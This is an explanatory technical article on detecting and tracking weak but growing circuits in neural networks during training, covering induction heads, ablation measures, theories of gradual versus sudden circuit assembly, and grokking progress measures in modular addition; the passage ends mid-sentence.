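# Identifying and tracking weak but growing circuits during neural network training

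## Circuits, checkpoints and what it means for a circuit to be weak

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Circuits form during training, the automatic process that adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine what it computes. For part of training, a circuit may be too weak to change anything a user or tester would notice. Researchers who study weak but growing circuits want to know whether they can find a circuit at this stage, whether they can follow it as training strengthens it and perhaps replaces its parts, and whether its presence predicts what the model will do.

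The interest in early detection comes largely from AI safety. Behavioural tests detect an ability only once the model has it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model can gain a capability within a short stretch of training, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one. A developer who saw a hazardous ability forming could filter the training data or return to an earlier copy of the model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) include predicting when a model might learn specific abilities among the goals of research into the internal workings of networks. Nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective, because researchers analyse a finished circuit and then look for it in earlier copies of the same model.

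### Components, circuits and checkpoints

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position it keeps a running list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The layers of the network work on this list in turn. Each layer holds several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks all read from the stream and add their results back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after L layers is therefore a plain sum:

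$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here h₀ stands for the token itself, Attn_k for the combined output of the heads in layer k, and MLP_k for the output of that layer's MLP block. A last step turns the final sum into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it as the next token.

A component is whatever unit a researcher counts as one part of a circuit, usually an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. In a graph of the network, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is a subgraph whose members jointly produce some behaviour. Researchers choose the unit partly for convenience. Sharkey and colleagues caution that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit drawn in these units may not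 match whatever divisions the network really has.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Some developers publish their checkpoints, and much of the research on growing circuits depends on these releases. For example, Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a public text dataset, comes with checkpoints from throughout training.

To learn whether a component matters, a researcher has to interfere with it. Ablation removes the component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, and compares the output before and after. Activation patching replaces the contribution with the value the same component takes on another input. Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and gives a high logit to "sat". The researcher also runs "The dog sat on the mat. The cat", in which the earlier "cat" is missing. Copying one head's activation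 from the second run into the first, and leaving everything else to proceed as normal, shows how much that head's response to the earlier "cat" contributed. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a set of components S on an input x is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where f is the model, M is a measure of performance such as the logit of "sat", and h̃ is the substituted activation. A positive value means that S was supporting the answer.

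Researchers can also use the same tools to corrupt everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much of the model's performance survives, which is called faithfulness. Proposed circuits seldom pass every test. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour, partly because other pathways can perform some of the same functions.

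### The induction head

The induction head is the standard example of a circuit whose growth researchers have observed. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, this attention head predicts B when A appears again. It relies on another head in an earlier layer. We can use the cat sentence again, treating each word as one token.

The partner is a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. At the first "sat", it attends to "cat" and records in the stream at that position that the preceding word was "cat". In a later layer, at the second "cat", the induction head compares the current word with those records. The best match is at "sat", so the head attends there and copies the word it finds, which raises the logit of "sat" as the next word. If the model then produces "sat", the same two steps favour "on", and the process repeats through the rest of the sentence.

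A one-layer transformer cannot do this. A single head computes each attention score from the current token and the token it might attend to, and the representation at "sat" has no information about the previous token unless an earlier head has copied it there. With both heads in place, the rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads on repeated strings of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help.

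The two-step account is good but incomplete, even in tiny models. In a replication published alongside the original study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of real heads with idealised ones. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference produced by ablating the previous-token head. A simple version of the induction head's pattern recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added 10 percentage points.

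That original study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), followed 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters through training. Its aim was to explain in-context learning, measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Loss is the penalty for a poor prediction, measured here in nats. A drop of 0.4 nats multiplies the typical probability on the right token by about 1.5. In models with more than one layer, the drop between the two tokens stayed below 0.15 nats early in training, climbed to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed flat. The smaller models changed somewhat earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared abruptly during the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump there. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the jump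 in in-context learning.

Two changes happening at the same time is only weak evidence that one caused the other, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let every head mix the previous token's information directly into the current token's, so the model no longer needed a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. In small models without MLP blocks, ablation showed that induction heads were responsible for almost all in-context learning.

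The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on them, and they acknowledge that some broader change, such as the network becoming able to combine its layers, might produce both the heads and the jump. They also had fewer checkpoints for the large models. They saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, which puts about forty checkpoints inside the window of change. They saved the large models at doubling intervals, at about 2.1 billion tokens and next at about 4.3 billion, so most of them have only one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion. A circuit could grow gradually between two such checkpoints and still seem to appear suddenly.

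### Four meanings of "strength"

When researchers say a circuit is getting stronger, they may mean any of four quantities, all of which they can measure for induction heads.

**Size in the weights.** Olsson and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices along the path from previous-token heads to a later head's matching step, then took the trace of the product, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. A large positive trace means the path favours matching a token with another copy of itself. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal version of the task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace. It also finds that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head, and derives a law for how long the head takes to appear.

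**Clarity of the pattern.** The prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues is the average share of attention that a head, run on repeated random text, gives to the tokens induction would pick out. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses a related measure called "induction strength", which is attention to the correct label in the context minus attention to the incorrect one. Despite its name, induction strength measures only where the head attends, and a head can attend to the right token without doing anything useful with it.

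**Causal effect on the output.** This is the quantity that ablation and patching measure: how far the model's predictions move when the component goes.

**Contribution to correct answers.** A component can have a large effect on the output and still make the correct answer less likely. Olsson and colleagues tracked models' predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, in which "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models became worse at predicting "Potter" after induction heads formed, probably because an induction head, working as described, copied the earlier pattern and favoured "Dursley".

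A small calculation shows how much the four can differ even in a circuit that works as it should. In it, an induction head attends over 100 earlier tokens. Training raises the right token's matching score in equal steps, while the other 99 tokens score zero. Attention follows the usual softmax, so each token's share is proportional to the exponential of its score. If all its attention went to the right token, the head would add 6 to the logit of the right word, but the rest of the model gives a wrong word a logit 5 higher than the right word's.

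| Matching score (weights) | Attention on the right token (pattern) | Logit added to the right word (causal effect) | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.06 | wrong |
| 2 | 7% | 0.42 | wrong |
| 4 | 36% | 2.13 | wrong |
| 6 | 80% | 4.82 | wrong |
| 8 | 97% | 5.81 | right |

The weights grow at a constant rate. The first quarter of that growth yields about 6 per cent of the final causal effect, and the middle half yields most of the rest. Accuracy stays at zero until the last row, where a modest further gain in the logit makes the answer correct. Someone tracking only accuracy would see a sudden new ability, even though the weights never change abruptly. Grokking, in which test accuracy jumps suddenly long after a model has fitted its training data, is a well-studied case of the same mismatch.

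Examples from real models are less clear-cut. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying, meaning that they attended to the right token and then made it less likely. In the small models, a scheduled reduction in weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) caused a visible bend in the weight measure at about 5 billion tokens. This bend was unrelated to the induction heads, which had formed well before then. Ablating one induction head in a six-layer model had the opposite effect on in-context learning from ablating the other induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why.

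Measuring causal effect can also mislead. If two heads do similar work, removing either may change little because the other remains. The result also depends on the ablation method. The ablations that Olsson and colleagues chiefly report remove one head's output while holding every head's attention pattern fixed at its original value. This is a sensible way to isolate what a head copies, but it preserves the main contribution of a previous-token head, which is to steer the induction head's attention. A previous-token head can therefore seem to have little effect in this test even when the circuit would fail without it.

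### A working definition

Causal effect is still the best basis for a definition. Weights and attention patterns can grow in a component that nothing downstream uses, and correct answers come too late to be of help. Let C be a set of components. At each checkpoint t, let E_t be the average drop in some continuous measure of performance, over a fixed set of inputs, when a researcher ablates or patches all of C together. Then C is a weak but growing circuit over a run of checkpoints if:

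1. at the first of them, E_t is small compared with what the behaviour requires, and the behaviour is not yet visible;
2. E_t is nonetheless above noise, for instance larger than the effect of ablating random sets of components of the same size;
3. E_t rises over the successive checkpoints by more than the error of measurement.

The threshold for "small" is a convention. The second row of the table would count as small under most thresholds, since the head adds 0.42 to a logit that needs 5, or about 8 per cent, with no visible effect on the model's answers. The measure has to be continuous, such as a logit difference, because accuracy would be zero in each of the first four rows. Ablating the whole set at once reduces the risk that one member compensates for the loss of another.

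The third condition is needed because an early effect may not last. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* follows a two-layer model that reaches near-perfect accuracy on a synthetic task. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but the same cut at earlier checkpoints raised the loss. Those heads had been helping directly, perhaps through simpler word associations, until the induction heads in the second layer took over. Testing a single early checkpoint would have shown a small but real causal effect, without showing that it would mostly disappear later in training.

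The definition also leaves out precursors, which are parts that must be in place before the full circuit can work. For example, a previous-token head that forms before any induction head may have a clear attention pattern and well-developed weights, yet contribute nothing to induction because no later head uses its output. Ablation alone will tend to miss this head. Attention patterns will reveal it, along with other previous-token heads that no induction head ever uses.

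## Whether circuits grow gradually or assemble at once

The definition above is useful only if circuits spend some time weak, because a circuit that formed within a few training steps would have no early stage to detect. Researchers have not settled whether circuits form gradually. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying networks through the abrupt changes that occur in training, and a reader asked whether anyone could see an algorithm inside a network before it became established. Daniel Murfet, a co-author, replied that performance lags behind the internal change and that other measures seem to change earlier, but he could not say whether they change early enough to show a structure as it starts to form.

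There are three main accounts of how a circuit forms. If growth is gradual, every part of the circuit is weak at first and all the parts strengthen together, so measurements of the circuit's causal effect at successive checkpoints would show a small value rising. If assembly is sudden, the parts have to line up at the same moment by chance, and the same measurements would show little but noise until the circuit forms. If assembly is ordered, the parts form one after another, so early parts would be detectable on their own while the effect of the whole circuit stayed near zero.

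### Gradual growth

The simplest model of gradual growth has two parts, of strength a and b, and a circuit whose output is their product ab. Multiplication is a natural choice because the later part works on whatever the earlier part supplies. In an induction circuit, a could stand for how well the previous-token head records the preceding word, and b for how well the induction head uses that record. If either is zero, so is the output. The correct output is 1, and the loss is

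$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

Training adjusts each strength in proportion to how much the adjustment lowers the loss. In the limit of very small steps, which mathematicians call gradient flow, this gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1 - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1 - ab)$$

Each part grows at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, so two weak parts strengthen each other slowly. Let u be the product ab. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − u). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, which makes a² + b² equal to 2u, and so

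$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1 - u)$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting at 0.01, the circuit's strength u reaches 0.1 after about 1.2 time units, 0.5 after about 2.3 and 0.9 after about 3.4. It therefore spends just over half of the time to half strength below 0.1. This early stretch looks flat on an ordinary graph, but u is multiplying by nearly the same factor in every unit of time, so its logarithm rises in almost a straight line. A researcher with enough checkpoints could extend that line to estimate when the circuit will start to matter.

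This kind of forecast becomes less reliable when the circuit has more parts. For three equal parts, the equation is du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(1 − u). From the same starting point, the circuit takes about 3.8 time units to reach 0.5 and spends about 2.6 of them below 0.1. The weak stage is longer, but the percentage growth rate increases during it, so a straight line through the early points would predict too late an arrival.

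The same mathematics describes some real but very simple networks. A deep linear network stacks several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them, so its output depends on the product of the layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved its training dynamics in 2013. Under suitable starting conditions, each independent pattern in the data follows the equation above, with the 1 replaced by the strength of that pattern. Strong patterns therefore rise before weak ones, even though none depends on another. Saxe's lecture slides, *Models of representation learning dynamics*, compare the error curves of shallow and deep networks to show how depth complicates learning. Boix-Adserà, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) list solvable settings like this among five lines of work that point towards a scientific theory of deep learning, though they look to such settings for intuition about realistic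 networks.

Gradual growth is harder to explain when a task seems to offer no reward for partial progress. In the sparse parity task, a network sees n random bits and must predict whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd, without being given which k bits matter. Even knowing k − 1 of them gives only a 50% chance of a correct answer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on this task. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped, after a number of steps that grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. Blind search through the possible sets of bits would take a similar time.

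Barak and colleagues nevertheless showed mathematically that the network makes gradual progress rather than searching blindly. An untrained network responds very slightly to combinations of many bits, including combinations of the relevant ones. As a result, training pushes the weights on the relevant bits a little harder than the others, and this difference builds up long before the loss or accuracy moves. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) gives the size of the difference as about n^(−(k−1)/2) for k relevant bits out of n. Ignoring constants, that is 0.02 for three relevant bits out of 50 and 0.0004 for five. Gradual growth can therefore be very hard to measure. It is much easier to see in networks that learn modular addition, where researchers know the finished circuit.

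### Sudden assembly

Dong's own account is quite different. It treats the formation of a circuit as a rare event, like the appearance of the first stable crystal in a solution. All the parts have to align in the same attempt, and an incomplete set brings no reward, so training does not preserve it. Suppose that each of three parts has a one-in-ten chance of aligning in any attempt. If training kept each part as it formed, and worked on them one at a time, the circuit would take 30 attempts on average. If all three have to align together, it takes 1,000. In Dong's equation, the rate of formation is

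$$J = N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K} - D$$

where N is the number of places in which the circuit could form, ν is the frequency of attempts, and σ(c) depends on the share c of relevant examples in the training data. K is the number of parts that have to align, β is the cost of each, and D is the rate at which training destroys what has formed.

Dong tested this against step-by-step assembly with small two-layer transformers on a version of the parity task. Some networks first learned part of the circuit through a series of easier tasks, and Dong measured how long they took to learn the rest. Circuits of three, four and five parts, each with three parts missing, took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps, respectively. The training time seemed to depend on the number of missing parts rather than the total.

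This finding alone does not favour sudden assembly, because the wait would also depend only on what was missing if training kept each part as it formed. Each extra missing part would add a roughly constant number of steps if parts accumulate, but would multiply the wait by a constant factor if they have to align together. Dong reports that the increases were not constant, and that one more missing part in the parity task multiplied the time by more than 11. That is hard to explain by accumulation. The medians are imprecise, though, because each came from only 8 to 16 runs, and the confidence intervals for the three circuits all overlap between 1,275 and 8,050 steps.

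The result also depends largely on the choice of task. Dong proves that, in this version of parity, a predictor that reads only some of the relevant bits cannot beat chance, but the proof leaves open whether language tasks have the same property. This property rules out step-by-step assembly by design, but not gradual growth. In the product model, a circuit with a = 1 and b = 0 has no output, but one with a = b = 0.1 has a small output and grows. Barak and colleagues describe hidden progress of this kind, in which every part is slightly present and none is complete.

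The spread of times at which the circuit forms is better evidence for chance. Dong trained 60 networks from different random starting points in each of several conditions. When learning was easy, they all acquired the circuit at nearly the same time. In the two hardest conditions, the waits were close to memoryless, meaning that a network's chance of forming the circuit in the next step was about the same however long it had already trained. Adding attention heads shortened the wait in these hard conditions, as expected if each head offers another chance to form the circuit.

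However, these runs used a different task, in which the network had to add several earlier tokens. Dong found that networks trained on sums of three or more tokens had learned an algebraic shortcut that needs only two, and withdrew those runs as evidence of how much each part adds to the wait. The timing result still stands, but a memoryless wait shows only that one chance event accounts for most of the wait. A single difficult part that forms after several easy ones would produce the same spread of waiting times, and extra heads would speed that up too.

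Noise may explain why Barak and colleagues found steady progress while Dong found that progress depended on chance. If each batch of training examples is too small, random variation outweighs the slight push towards the relevant bits. Dong cites earlier experiments in which arrival times were nearly fixed when each step used all the data, but memoryless when batches were small. Both accounts could therefore be correct for the same task under different training settings.

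Dong's evidence for language models comes partly from ablating parts of circuits in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. Dong tested seven abilities, including copying and subject–verb agreement, at checkpoints near the time they appeared. In the 32 cases that allowed a comparison, ablating one part left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, while ablating a random head left all of it. If each part contributed an equal share, 50 to 83 per cent would have remained. This shows that the parts depend on one another, but it doesn't show how they formed, because a product ab falls to zero when either a or b does, even if it grew slowly. The size of the drop is also partly due to how Dong chose the parts, since a head counted as one only if ablating it alone did serious damage.

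Judging by other figures in the same paper, assembly seems to depend much less on chance in language models than in the parity task. Dong estimates β for Pythia at about 0.23, which means that each extra part multiplies the wait by only about 1.26, compared with more than 11 for parity. Dong's explanation, which is close to ordered assembly, is that most parts of a real circuit are useful by themselves and form early, leaving only a small final step that requires joint alignment.

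Dong's account also allows for weak circuits, but many do not survive. When Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on text mixed with repeated passages, induction did not form in any of the 12 runs where the passages made up 26 per cent or less of each batch. It formed in 4 of 5 runs at 28 per cent. Below the threshold, partial circuits appeared, stalled and dissolved, so an early signal could be a false alarm. Gradual growth can also produce a threshold, so an early signal that fades does not prove that circuits assemble suddenly. In the three-part product model, for example, if each part decays at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time, a circuit that starts below about 0.008 shrinks to nothing, while one that starts at 0.01 grows smoothly.

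### Ordered assembly

Researchers can directly test how the parts of an induction head interact by supplying some of them in advance. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained small transformers on a synthetic task while clamping chosen activations, which means holding them at set values throughout training. For example, they could clamp an activation to the value it would have if one step of the circuit already worked perfectly, then watch the remaining steps develop.

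Three sub-circuits interact to produce the abrupt fall in the loss, even though each can develop smoothly. One carries the previous token's information forward, one matches the current token against it, and one copies the answer to the output. A change in the training data may slow one of these steps more than the others, which helps explain why such a change can shift when the loss falls.

The product model predicts roughly this. If a is fixed at 1, the equation for the other part becomes db/dt = 1 − b. Starting from 0.01, b reaches 0.5 in about 0.7 time units instead of 2.3, with no slow start. The clamping experiments therefore fit gradual growth well, and they show that behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in any one part. They do not establish that the parts must form in a particular order, although in Pythia previous-token heads become measurable before induction heads.

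*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides evidence of order in larger language models. It studies how a model labels a new sentence after seeing examples with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In the fully trained models, attention heads called readers attend to examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their label. An internal signal called a gate strengthens this behavior when some label has appeared more than once. Without a repeat, the readers tend to attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

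Gao and Gao then looked for these functions in earlier checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. They tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and five of the 7-billion-parameter model, using 30 prompts at each checkpoint.

| Function | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
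| Withholding a label when none has repeated | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Choosing a label by the sentence's class | Never appears | Appears by 630 billion tokens |

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit assembles in this order, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The evidence that copying precedes withholding comes only from the smaller model, and the evidence that withholding precedes choosing by class only from the larger one. They also inferred the last two functions from the models' answers without measuring the readers' causal effect at each checkpoint, so the readers could have been growing for a long time before the answers changed.

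They argue that the order follows from what each part needs, since a model cannot gate a copying process that doesn't exist yet. This doesn't explain why the gate should come before the readers. When Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task, the models in all six runs on two ordinary data mixtures learned to choose labels by class without forming a gate. A gate appeared only when they changed the data so that choosing a label was likely to be wrong unless a label had repeated. The order in OLMo-2 may therefore reflect the training data more than any strict dependency between the parts.

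In their analysis of the finished Qwen3-4B model, about ninety readers share the work of one stage, and no single head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer. Such a stage could grow one head at a time, even if the circuit fails when the whole stage is missing. The stages could therefore form in order while each one grows gradually.

### Pruning and precipitation

These accounts reflect two informal pictures of where circuits come from. In the pruning picture, an untrained network already contains rough versions of many circuits, and training strengthens the useful ones while the rest fade. The idea draws on Frankle's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which showed that image-recognition networks contain, from early in training, small subnetworks that can train alone to the full network's accuracy.

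*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* uses this picture to explain how an induction circuit gets started. Each of the circuit's two heads reduces the loss only if the other is present, so it is not obvious why either would begin to form. But if a random head spreads its attention evenly over earlier tokens, it gives a future induction head a little information, and training can then improve both. In the product model, this corresponds to starting with a and b slightly above zero.

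Frankle's results do not provide a method of early detection. Frankle trained each network to the end, pruned it, and rewound the surviving weights to their earlier values. The subnetwork was there early on, but Frankle needed the finished network to find it. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, John Wentworth doubts that an untrained network contains anything as complete as a neuron that responds to dogs. There are so many possible circuits that no network could contain most of them ready-made.

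*Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions* proposes a picture that starts with less structure. The essay, which describes its own argument as somewhat non-rigorous, compares training to solid silver chloride forming in a liquid. Small clusters of ions form, and the ones large enough to survive grow and later rearrange themselves. The essay suggests that weak, fragile "proto-circuits" similarly appear early in training, many of them roughly equivalent. Training reinforces the stronger ones more because they reduce the loss more, while the weaker ones fade or merge into them.

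The pruning and precipitation pictures differ in whether a researcher trying to detect a circuit early can rely on any one candidate. Under pruning, the circuit that eventually survives is present from the beginning and should mostly strengthen. If precipitation is right, most early candidates disappear, and which ones survive depends on small accidents, so tracking a single candidate would often mislead. Measuring the combined effect of all the candidates for the same function would then be safer.

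Both pictures assume that researchers can say where one circuit ends and another begins. Without such boundaries, claims that a circuit existed at initialisation or that one proto-circuit outgrew another mean little. The precipitation essay acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of a circuit, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* finds that circuits identified in transformers do not strictly have the properties of an ideal circuit. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning can "find" circuits that were not really present in the original model. This is a particular danger at early checkpoints, because pruning a half-trained network until the remainder can do a task may itself create the ability.

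The precipitation essay proposes using training to draw circuit boundaries, on the basis that two components share some structure if disturbing one changes how the other develops. Clamping is one such experiment, and researchers can run it without deciding in advance exactly which components belong together.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Researchers could better test the three accounts by measuring the whole circuit before the behaviour appears, repeating part of the training, and supplying finished parts of the circuit. Whether accuracy rises gradually or jumps would not show which account is right, because it can jump under all three.

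| Observation | Gradual growth | Sudden assembly | Ordered assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating all the parts together, before the behaviour appears | Small but rising across checkpoints | Mostly noise, with brief rises that fade | Near zero until the last necessary part begins to form |
| Arrival times when training restarts from one early checkpoint with the data in a new order | Close together | Widely scattered | Scattered only if a remaining part forms by chance |
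| Effect of supplying one finished part | The slow start shrinks or disappears | The average wait falls, but the scatter remains | Only the parts that depend on it form sooner |

Restarting training several times from the same checkpoint would be an especially good way to distinguish these possibilities. The copies should acquire the behaviour at about the same time if they all start with a weak circuit that is already growing, and at very different times if the circuit still depends on a lucky alignment. Varying the batch size in these restarts would also test whether noise explains the disagreement over parity. If it does, larger batches should make the copies acquire the behaviour at more similar times.

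Even with closely spaced checkpoints, flat ablation measurements would not settle whether the circuit was growing. The push that Barak and colleagues identified can be so small that noise hides it. Before concluding that there was no growth, a researcher would need to show that the measurements could have detected growth of the expected size.

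## Measuring growth when the finished circuit is known

The clearest measurements of a circuit growing before it affects behaviour come from small networks trained on modular addition. Researchers know the finished circuit well enough to write it as a formula, so they can go back to earlier checkpoints and measure only the part of the output that the formula describes. This removes much of the noise that could hide a weak circuit.

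Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. Sums wrap around after 112, like hours on a clock, so 112 + 1 gives 0. Each network received two numbers and an equals sign, and produced a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and was tested on the rest.

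Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy stayed low and climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in these experiments was a single training step. This delayed jump in test accuracy is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

### The circuit for modular addition

The trained network represents numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the embedding (the network's first layer of weights) stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention heads and the MLP block then combine the two inputs, using the identities

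$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The output weights compare that angle with the angle of every possible answer c, and add up the results over several frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here α_k is the strength of frequency k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, only five of the 56 possible frequencies mattered: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They call these the key frequencies.

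The same method works by hand for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. At frequency 2, every angle doubles. The scores for the seven possible answers are then:

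| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone gives 2 the highest score, but its lead over the highest-scoring wrong answers is only 0.38. Adding the two frequencies raises the lead to 1.6, because both waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Adding frequencies matters more with 113 possible answers. Frequency 14 alone gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8, but frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990.

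Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. The formula with five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Deleting everything except the key frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. Deleting the key frequencies instead reduced the network's performance to chance. The natural unit of this circuit is therefore a frequency, which no single head or neuron carries alone.

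### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure is a number computed from a model's internals that changes smoothly as a mechanism forms, before behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues built two of them from the ablations. Both begin by splitting the logits for each pair of inputs into waves, using a Fourier transform:

$$z = z_0 + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{rest}}$$

In this sum z₀ is a constant, z_key contains the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and z_rest contains everything else.

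**Restricted loss** is the loss when z_rest is zero. If it falls, the circuit is becoming able to do the task by itself.

**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when z_key is set to zero. If it rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network is increasingly relying on the circuit for answers it had memorised. The gap between the two losses is the effect of ablating the whole circuit at once, so it is an instance of E_t from the working definition above, measured on training pairs.

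Applied to the saved checkpoints, the two measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls along with training loss | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Continues to fall | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

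The circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs, more than half the time the network needed to finish learning, while test performance did not visibly improve. The strengths of the five cosine terms in the logits also rose smoothly. Test accuracy jumped during clean-up, after the general circuit had formed, as the network lost what it had memorised. Accuracy calculated from the key frequencies alone improved earlier than ordinary accuracy, so the network could already have answered many unseen questions if the rest of its output had been removed.

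Four more runs from different random starting points went through the same phases. All five finished memorising by about 1,400 epochs, but the circuit formed at different times. In a typical run without weight decay, the network never generalised and the excluded loss did not rise. This is a useful control because a measure that rose in every long run would not work as a warning. However, one run gives little evidence about how often false alarms would occur.

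### Competition between memorising and general circuits

A circuit that can already solve the task may have no visible effect because another circuit outweighs it on unseen inputs. Suppose that a memorising circuit and a general one together add 10 to the logit of the right answer on every training pair. On an unseen pair, the general circuit adds the same amount to the right answer's logit, but the memorising circuit adds its share to a wrong answer's. If the general circuit contributes 4 and the memorising circuit 6, the network gets every training pair right and every unseen pair wrong. If those contributions are reversed, it gets every pair right. Test accuracy has then jumped from zero to 100 per cent, although the general circuit has grown by only half and training performance has not changed.

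Training would move strength from one circuit to the other only if something favoured the general one, since both fit the training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay does so. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ stands for all the weights and α sets the cost of large ones. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits from smaller weights. Grokking then needs a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Memorisation comes first, and training later lowers the total cost by shifting strength to the general circuit.

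Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising, compete. Each table's strength is the product of two weights, as in the product model of gradual growth described above, so it grows slowly from a low starting value. The simulation reproduced grokking when the general table was slower to learn and more efficient than the memorising one. When the general table was less efficient, it never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell immediately.

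The efficiency account also makes predictions about the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows, while a general circuit already handles new examples. At some critical dataset size the two should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers:

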